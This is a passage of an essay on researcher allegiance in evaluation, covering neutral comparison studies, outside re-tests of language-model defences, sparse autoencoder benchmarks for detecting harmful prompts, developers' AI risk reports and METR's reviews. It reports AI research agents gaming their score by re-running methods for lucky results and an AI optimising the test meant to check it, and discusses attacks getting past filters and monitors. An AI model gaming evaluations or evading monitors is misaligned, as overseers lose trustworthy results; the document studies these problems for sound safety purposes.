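Boulesteix and Eugster want researchers to run, and journals to publish, more *neutral comparison studies*, which are designed to compare methods without introducing a new one. Their authors are reasonably neutral towards all the methods and choose the metrics, methods and datasets for reasons they can state. The closest equivalent in medicine is a large late-stage trial, and Boulesteix and Eugster ask whether anyone would accept a medical literature with only small early trials.

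Boulesteix and Eugster advise caution about seeking neutral comparisons in existing papers by ignoring each paper's own method and comparing the others, because authors spend less effort on methods they did not invent and may underestimate them. Authors also reuse earlier results. In one paper in the SMOTE review, six columns of results were identical, on all nine shared datasets, to those another research group had already published. A reviewer who treated the two papers as separate evidence would count the same experiment twice.

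Neutral studies have limits too. Boulesteix and Eugster say these studies often include only 10 to 15 datasets, which is probably too few given how much results vary between datasets. A neutral study can identify methods that often do well, but because no method works best on all data, it cannot guarantee that one of them will suit a particular problem.

If authors overstate the value of their own methods, those methods should do worse in other people's papers. Buchka and colleagues (2021) surveyed papers comparing ways to prepare a type of molecular data for analysis. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the survey found more favourable evaluations of methods in the papers that introduced them than in later, more neutral papers.

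Nießl and colleagues then investigated the reasons with an experiment they call *cross-design validation*. They took two methods for the same task, repeated the tests from each method's original paper, and then tested each method using the other paper's datasets, competitors and metrics. They did this for two tasks in biology, sorting cancer patients into groups with similar disease and finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions. They considered only papers with public code that ran without errors, which excluded most of the papers they looked at.

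| Method | Task | Result with its authors' design | Result with the other team's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer groups | Clearly better than all three competitors | Among the three worst at finding groups whose survival differed significantly |
| NEMO | Cancer groups | Best or close to best | Still better than all three competitors |
| SFMEB | Gene activity | First in 13 of 15 settings | Worse than every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
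| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good, with failures in some settings | Worse than every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse on the other team's design. The researchers also changed the datasets, competitors and metrics separately, and found that the datasets made the most difference. This was surprising for the cancer methods because both teams had used the same public source. PINSPlus's team had tested it on 34 cancer types, including all ten used to test NEMO, and on that team's version of the data PINSPlus found significant survival differences for nine of those ten. The two teams had prepared the data differently, for example by keeping different measurements, which seems to account for most of PINSPlus's decline.

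NEMO's stability may be due to its test design. Its authors had already used the design to benchmark other methods, so they had less opportunity to adapt it to NEMO.

Nießl and colleagues caution that four methods are too few for general conclusions, and they do not assume that any of the original authors manipulated their tests. One error they found had worked against SFMEB's own authors. A default option in the software for SFMEB's tests had miscalculated some competitors' scores, and correcting the error increased SFMEB's lead.

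They also suggest that expertise may explain part of the decline, because they had to choose settings for methods they did not know well, and the inventors might have chosen better ones. The field of application also matters. SFMEB's advantage is that it avoids a data-adjustment step that can go wrong, but MBCdeg's tests contained little that would reveal this. A competing team's test design may also suit that team's own method, so a poor result on it is not necessarily fairer than the original.

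The same treatment would suit the dispute between SafeChain's inventors and outsiders over whether training on that dataset makes reasoning models less accurate. A third team could train both groups' models on SafeChain and on the outsiders' DirectRefusal data, then test them with both groups' benchmarks and judges, changing one of these factors at a time. If the loss of accuracy appeared only on certain benchmarks, the choice of benchmark would be a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the inventors' stake in SafeChain.

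### Re-testing defences for language models

AI safety has at least one large re-test by outsiders. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had near-zero failure rates in their developers' own tests, but in the re-test most of the 12 failed in over 90% of attempts.

The researchers chose the 12 defences for variety, not at random, so we cannot use the result to estimate what share of all published defences would fail. It does show that, for several kinds of defence, a near-zero failure rate in a developer's own test can be badly wrong. The error is far larger than in the SMOTE literature, where the best variants scored less than 0.01 above the original method in the independent benchmark.

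People who specialise in attacks also have a stake, because breaking a defence makes a better paper than failing to break it. Their stake matters less than a developer's, because a successful attack demonstrates a weakness whatever the attacker's motives, provided that the attacker tested a fair version of the defence and others can confirm the failure. A developer who reports no successful attacks may have stopped looking too soon.

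## Sparse autoencoders tested by their own advocates

Authors who test their own methods usually report success. In 2025, however, researchers who had helped to develop sparse autoencoders, which are used to study what happens inside AI models, compared them with much simpler tools and published unfavourable results.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so people learn little by reading the numbers one at a time. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a much longer list of numbers called *features*, nearly all of which are zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept that a person can recognise. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin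 and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the small model Gemma-2-2B. These replace 2,304 activations with 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 are active at once.

The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder computes the features *z* from the activations *x*. A decoder then multiplies each active feature by a fixed direction and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximate copy of the original activations. In a common design, training minimises

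‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer active. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they usually have another language model describe each feature from texts that activate it. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it, which produced a chatbot that brought up the bridge in its answers.

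The hope for safety is that developers could use such features to detect a disguised harmful request, or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described aims like these in a 2025 forum post. In a comment on the post, the researcher Sam Marks said many people had hoped for more: a complete and accurate account of a model's computations that they could check for danger.

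### Early successes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier evidence in favour of autoencoders. In three studies from 2024, researchers used them to remove bias from a classifier, to find unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model writing a certain kind of computer code. Each study examined a single example in detail, and the baselines varied in rigour. Two other teams reported that autoencoder features made better classifiers. One, led by Bricken at Anthropic, found a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse on one dataset.

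Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies in which autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task. A reviewer counting studies would have reported five in favour and two against. That count would not have shown how hard the tasks were or which methods the autoencoders were compared with. Marks, who led the study on removing bias, later acknowledged that a simple technique based on deleting words also did well on his task. He concluded that the task was easier than he had expected, and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones.

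### Detecting harmful intent

The DeepMind team had invested heavily in autoencoders. It had released an open collection of them, and Rajamanoharan had led the development of two popular designs. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to solve hard safety problems, they should already be able to compete with existing tools on some useful task.

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests in user prompts. The main baseline was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights learned from labelled examples. They expected the probe to do better on familiar types of prompt, but thought autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

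They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks. Others quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a count of its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and innocent tasks. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

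The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not separate the training examples properly. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. This probe scored 0.002 lower than the original on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the copy had probably lost information that the detector needed.

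Smith and colleagues then gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that their field had invested too much in them. They said their own results alone would not have justified this decision, but other teams had found similar problems. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

The test was unfair to autoencoders in one respect. While examining the autoencoder's features, the team had noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. They removed this and similar clues from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. A developer without an autoencoder might have missed the problem and deployed a worse probe.

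A commenter raised a more basic objection, that the labels reflect people's concept of harmful intent, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the concept the model uses. If the two differ slightly, a perfect autoencoder could perform worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The team had already written that they were no longer sure even an ideal autoencoder should outperform the probe. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which tool to use to detect harmful prompts, but weaker evidence about whether the autoencoder's features match the model's concepts.

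### More datasets and stronger baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. They compared the autoencoders with five baselines: logistic regression (a type of linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They tried ten settings of each baseline.

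They tested whether adding autoencoders would help someone who already had these five methods. In most of the tests, they used one set of examples to choose the best method for each dataset and another to measure its AUC. This avoided choosing settings by their final test scores, a common error in the SMOTE literature.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of adding autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight fall in average AUC |
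| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
| Changed test data | 8 datasets, some in another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

One feature failed on changed data because it responded to specific English words rather than to their meaning. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French.

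Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Bricken's team had found an advantage. At first, their autoencoder detectors used only the last token of each text and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the detectors could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but the baselines still used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that could learn which tokens mattered, the share fell to 8.7%.

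Bricken's team had also based its baseline on the whole text, as it had with the autoencoder, but it did so by taking the highest value of each raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly, probably because individual activations have no special meaning.

These percentages are vote counts, and they seem to involve few votes. According to the paper, the comparison used 60 datasets, but the percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46. The wider conclusion is better supported because it comes from average scores on the full collection of datasets.

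The researchers report that they too drew favourable conclusions at first and then had to reverse them. For example, they found through one feature that the AI-written texts in a dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones, a flaw that a detector could exploit. They later found the same flaw with logistic regression.

Some of the researchers' choices favoured the baselines. They took activations from the layer where the baselines did best, and tried five types of baseline but only one type of classifier on the autoencoder features. The tests could therefore have missed a small advantage for autoencoders, but probably not a large and general one.

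The two negative results are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, but a vote count would treat them as two separate studies. In another study, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an autoencoder did. Prompting and further training were also better than the autoencoder at making a model include a concept in its answers.

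The DeepMind researchers and Kantamneni and colleagues had a stake in autoencoders, so neither group's test was a neutral comparison study. But their unfavourable results are more convincing because that stake gave them a reason to favour the method. These cases show that committed researchers can publish against their own method, but they cannot settle whether allegiance biases research, because we don't know from them how often others leave such results unpublished.

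Reporting negative results may also have been easier for these researchers than for most. The DeepMind team could move to other ways of studying models, whereas a company that sold autoencoders would have had more to lose. The forum's moderators also rewarded candour, featuring the post partly because it reported negative results.

### Comparison with random features

Korznikov and colleagues had also worked on autoencoders, and had proposed a new design in 2025. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they made artificial activations from features they chose. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of the 3,200 features. They trained four existing autoencoder designs and gave each the correct number of features to find.

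When all 3,200 features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, found three features, although its reconstructions captured about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs between 7% and 9%.

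All four designs captured about 71% of the variation in that version, so the usual measure of copying accuracy could not distinguish the one that found 43% of the features from those that found 9% or less. The features they missed were mostly rare, which would matter for safety if a model used the features behind a hidden goal only occasionally.

The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real models. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data designed to be more realistic, and its results are less bleak. On the 4,096 most common features, supervised probes had an average F1 score of 0.974. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88, even though it was trained without labels.

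Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real models against baselines that were partly random. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder did. A third let the decoder's directions change during training, provided that each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

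The best baseline results were close to those of fully trained autoencoders. Descriptions of the baseline's features were 87% accurate at predicting when those features would be active, compared with 90% for the trained autoencoder. Detecting a concept from a single feature was 69% accurate with the baseline and 72% with the trained autoencoder. On a test of changing one fact in a model without disturbing others, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72.

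These results do not show that autoencoders are no better than random, because the baseline that came closest overall could change its directions during training. Training can account for 36% of the squared length (1 − 0.8²) of a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, and the baseline's encoder could learn freely. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the share of variation captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and their data support that criticism better than a verdict against the method.

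A feature that is easy to describe may have little practical use. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models and scored each on how understandable its features were likely to be to people and how well those features steered the model's answers. The rank correlation was 0.30 (0.16 to 0.42), which means that in a pair of autoencoders, the one with more understandable features was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers selected the features most likely to work for steering, the correlation disappeared. Their selection method also improved steering scores by 53% over the previous best method, so some earlier failures at steering may be due to a poor choice of features.

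### Looking for unknown concepts

Defenders mainly reply that critics tested autoencoders on the wrong task. In *Position*, a paper arguing for further research, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. A developer who wants to detect harmful intent can collect examples and train a probe. She cannot do this for a problem nobody has thought of, but an autoencoder gives her a list of candidates to search.

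One of their two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses from text. Given a set of headlines and the number of readers each attracted, the method finds autoencoder features that predict readership and has a language model describe them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines, which included asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. But the same five people wrote both the study reporting these results and the paper defending autoencoders, so the inventors were testing their own method.

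The other example comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used closely related tools to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After the model wrote a first line ending in "it", they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments in which they altered the features supported that explanation. It is a striking discovery about one model's behaviour, but it does not show how often the tools succeed.

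In another study that Peng and colleagues cite, researchers used autoencoder features to find out which answers people preferred in data for training chatbots. People often preferred toxic answers, a safety problem that a developer could address by finding and removing those answers.

Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features matter less in this kind of work because researchers can check a discovery without the autoencoder. For example, a researcher who suspects that toxic answers win can label the answers and count how often they do. This is a good argument for using autoencoders to find problems, but not for using them to show that a model has none. If an autoencoder misses most rare features, a developer who finds no sign of deception with it has learned very little.

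Critics accept much of the distinction but question whether autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind post agreed that autoencoders could suggest hypotheses, but thought it unclear whether they did so better than methods that need fewer resources and only examine a model's answers. Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to find faults in datasets, though they concede that an autoencoder can separate several patterns where a probe may show only the strongest.

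Marks disagreed with both sides about what makes interpretability valuable. He attributed only about 35% of its expected value to unexpected problems, and more to removing a known fault when no labelled data isolate it. His study of bias had tried to do this by removing information about gender from a classifier.

Sparse autoencoders sometimes outperform baselines on known concepts too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder detected instability in a reward model, which scores answers during training, better than a linear probe or a small neural network did. These baselines were meant to check whether the gain came from the autoencoder. But the check covered only one model and one dataset, so it is another single example, though with better baselines than some of the early examples had.

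By October 2026 there were enough studies of sparse autoencoders for a long vote count. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and examined why their results differed rather than counting votes. In a benchmark on controlling the language of a model's answers, editing activations directly scored 84.5 and using an autoencoder scored 42.3. The reviewers point out that the two methods were applied to different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

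In another study, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, an autoencoder-based method raised the score by 37.2 points with one wording of the prompt and by 3.0 with another. Each result would count as one vote in favour, although the first gain was about twelve times as large.

Lamsiyah and colleagues advise people who know what they want to detect to start with a well-tuned probe and to consider an autoencoder when they need a reusable set of features for exploring many questions. Peng and colleagues make a similar proposal. A regulator should therefore ask any developer that monitors harmful requests with an autoencoder how a linear probe performed on the same prompts.

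## Developers' reports on their own safeguards

A regulator who wants to know how well a commercial AI model's safeguards work usually has to start with a document from the company that built the model. The company chose most of the tests, ran them and wrote the summary, so researcher allegiance and reviewer allegiance can both affect the result. Tests that a developer runs on its own system are called *first-party evaluations*. In a *third-party evaluation*, an organisation that did not build the system runs the tests, although the developer may pay for them or control access to the system.

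### From many tests to one verdict

A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes how it did in the developer's tests. In a *risk report*, the developer combines such results with information about how it uses and monitors its models, then judges how much danger they pose. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (The sketch based on debate, discussed earlier, outlines one.)

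According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, a developer's own team usually begins by testing whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with building a biological weapon. If it has, the team adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer typically chooses the threshold, the tests and the level of risk it will accept.

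Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, draws on experience with earlier models, checks on the training process, and tests of whether the model could keep secrets or reason in ways people cannot read. These results have no common scale, so nobody could pool them like effect sizes or use a formula to get from them to the verdict. Anthropic had to weigh them by judgement, which makes the document a narrative review of the company's own work.

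The verdict also depends on how the developer combines its claims. If a system is safe only when five independent claims are all true, a developer who is 95% sure of each should be only 77% sure that the system is safe (0.95⁵). Layers of protection can have the opposite effect, because an attack has to get past every layer. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks get past both. A developer who assumes independence without testing it could therefore underestimate the share of missed attacks tenfold.

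Three days after publishing the Mythos update, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. It also clarified that some statements about risk covered only failures similar to those already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. Anthropic listed these changes openly, but readers of only the first version could have thought the evidence covered more than it did.

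### A verdict based on 16 answers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low" risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The concern is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could greatly speed up AI progress or dangerous science. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checked the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which lets a reader trace the verdict back to its evidence.

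Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule out much, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people gave the lowest-risk answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and said that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

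The lowest answer option covers every probability from zero to just under 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, which is not a very low risk, they would have ticked the same box and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR considered this a significant problem and suggested adding an option such as "<1%".

Anthropic also followed up only the answers that implied higher risk, so it would not have corrected any misreadings that made the risk look lower. In the survey's title and opening line, it told staff that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR classed the follow-up and the framing as minor issues. It had seen summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

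METR was also sceptical because people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR removed the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

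Even a perfect survey would have supported only part of the argument.

| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research | Agreed, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere |
| AI research is an early indicator for other fields | Probably right, but Anthropic should have argued for it |
| Without full automation, the risk is low | Uncertain, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still set its direction |
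| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Agreed, but the report's evidence is inadequate to show it |

METR agreed with the final verdict because of its own tests, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from those months of use when it released the model in February. METR published its review in May, so the review could correct the public record but could not influence the release.

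METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with Anthropic's conclusion. It found no critical issues, but only because outside evidence supported that conclusion. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough.

### A warning from aircraft safety

Engineers have long worried that people who write a safety case will find what they set out to show. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service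 was safe. An independent adviser had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended asking them to look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also complained that few people had evaluated whether safety cases work.

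Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them short, and have people who knew the aircraft write them in-house. To counter confirmation bias, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who develop methods for safety cases, asked writers to search for *defeaters* (reasons the argument might be wrong) and record how they dealt with each one.

Another reply is that engineers can be biased whatever method they use, and that an explicit argument at least lets critics see which claims to challenge. METR's review supports this, because METR could criticise the survey only after Anthropic had disclosed how much depended on it. But the Nimrod case shows that an explicit argument gives little protection if the outside reviewer does not read it critically.

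### What developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties.

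They scored the detail in each report from 0 to 3 on each topic, with 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64, and first-party reports scored lower on all seven topics. The paper's quarterly averages imply a score of 0.56 for the 186 release reports, so the 0.77 average probably includes results that developers published later.

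The way Reuel and colleagues found their sources favours third parties. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so nearly every paper had something to report on that topic. A developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the test. The gap in scores is therefore good evidence that developers publish little on these topics, but not that third-party tests are more reliable.

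Interviews with ten representatives of developers suggest that some of the omissions are deliberate. One said their company considered bias but played it down because of the political climate. Another said companies did not report environmental effects because they did not want to look bad. Environmental reporting was more detailed in earlier years and declined after the third quarter of 2023, so the lack of a method cannot fully explain its absence.

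Third parties cannot supply all the information that developers leave out of their reports. Only 8% of the release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties published almost nothing on the subject. To report on it, they would need the developer to disclose how many people it employed and where.

### Independent checks in alignment papers

Academic papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, may also lack outside checks. Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten such papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He coded the papers alone, using rules he had registered in advance.

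| Feature | Papers with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |

Navaie argues that independent verification cannot be common in the field because the upper limit is 27.8%. That limit accounts for chance in the sampling of papers, but not for errors in coding them. The measure is also strict, because a paper counted as verified only if it cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results. The re-test of 12 published defences, discussed earlier, would not have counted because it came after the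 original papers. The pilot therefore shows that outside checks are rare before publication, but not how often they happen afterwards.

Navaie has a stake in the result because he also proposes a remedy, and he uses the zero as his main empirical support for requiring independent verification. Anyone could check the finding by reading the same ten papers. He plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

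He proposes a code of eight principles. Among other things, researchers would register their plans, report failures, invite outsiders to attack their results, and keep a list of what remains uncertain. The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea would mainly have to label speculation clearly, while a claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles, with exceptions only for dangerous information. Researchers could withhold dangerous or confidential material if they recorded what they withheld and why.

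In a trial, raters who applied the code to eight papers had an agreement score of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but not that doing so improves research.

### AI agents as safety researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The behaviours included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

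Most of the tests came from public benchmarks by other researchers. The team decided which benchmarks and models to use, and how to score them. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method leaves any benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by improving only the easiest one.

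For each behaviour, the team also held out one benchmark that the agents never saw. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks, but some were more demanding tests than others. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, the held-out test had a different format and setting. For power seeking, it used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had trained against.

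Chen and colleagues then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool with which one AI model questions another over several turns to provoke bad behaviour. The methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. This was a fair final test, because the team had chosen the methods using the held-out benchmarks and selected nothing based on the Petri results. However, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, conducted the Petri conversations and judged them, so a blind spot that these models share could affect every stage.

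In the summary, the team describes the methods as "largely preserving general capability". The appendix shows that this description depends on the rule the team chose. A method failed the capability check only if its 95% interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. On the 200-prompt instruction-following test, a method could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them.

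Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. If the intervals separate only after a fall of 11 to 13 points, a fall of about 8 to 9 points (11/√2 to 13/√2) is already significant on the usual test. By that standard, all five of the larger losses are significant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. A reader who saw only the summary would not learn that every method lost some ability to follow instructions.

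The team also compared its agents with people, collecting 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent-designed method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the winning agent method was the best of about 150. The team says this is not a direct comparison and that taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the agents' result.

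Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of those cases, the agent had re-run the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 was a method the team reported as its best. The true rate could be higher, because another Claude model did the checking and might have missed some attempts.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing this score, so Petri no longer provided a separate test.

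An outsider could repeat much of the main study because the small models and most of the benchmarks are public, but repeating it exactly would also require the agents' code and training data. Checking the Opus 4.8 result would require Anthropic's cooperation because the early version is internal. Under Navaie's code, claims like these would require an independent replication or a hostile outside test because they concern reducing deception. The held-out benchmarks make the study stronger than most papers in which inventors test their own methods, but they do not replace a test by another team.

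### What outside evaluators depend on

Developers have advantages in evaluating their own models because they know how they trained them, can test them before release, and can examine versions without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. But a developer that knows its model well can also predict which tests will produce favourable results, and unfavourable results could delay a product. The best check would combine the developer's access with an outsider's freedom to report unfavourable results, but developers often set the terms of outsiders' access.

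METR reviewed the risk report under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic request redactions or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR published strong criticism. But if developers can veto reviews, readers may see only the ones developers find acceptable, which is a form of publication bias. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

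Readers also need to know whether redactions hide anything important. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside an internal review and one by METR. METR's reviewers saw drafts with and without redactions for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that METR redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. Such a statement helps if readers trust the reviewer.

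Outside review can also be optional. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

An evaluator that charges developers also has a reason to keep them as customers. METR has said that it does not charge for its evaluations, but an evaluator without fees relies on donors and on developers' willingness to grant access. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Some career overlap between evaluators and developers is hard to avoid when few people have the necessary expertise, but it may make evaluators reluctant to criticise former colleagues or possible future employers.

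*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system closer to financial auditing. Auditors would examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. Each audit would provide one of four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

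Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. If each of five auditors had an independent 20% chance of approving an inadequate safeguard, a developer who could try them in turn would have a 67% chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.8⁵).

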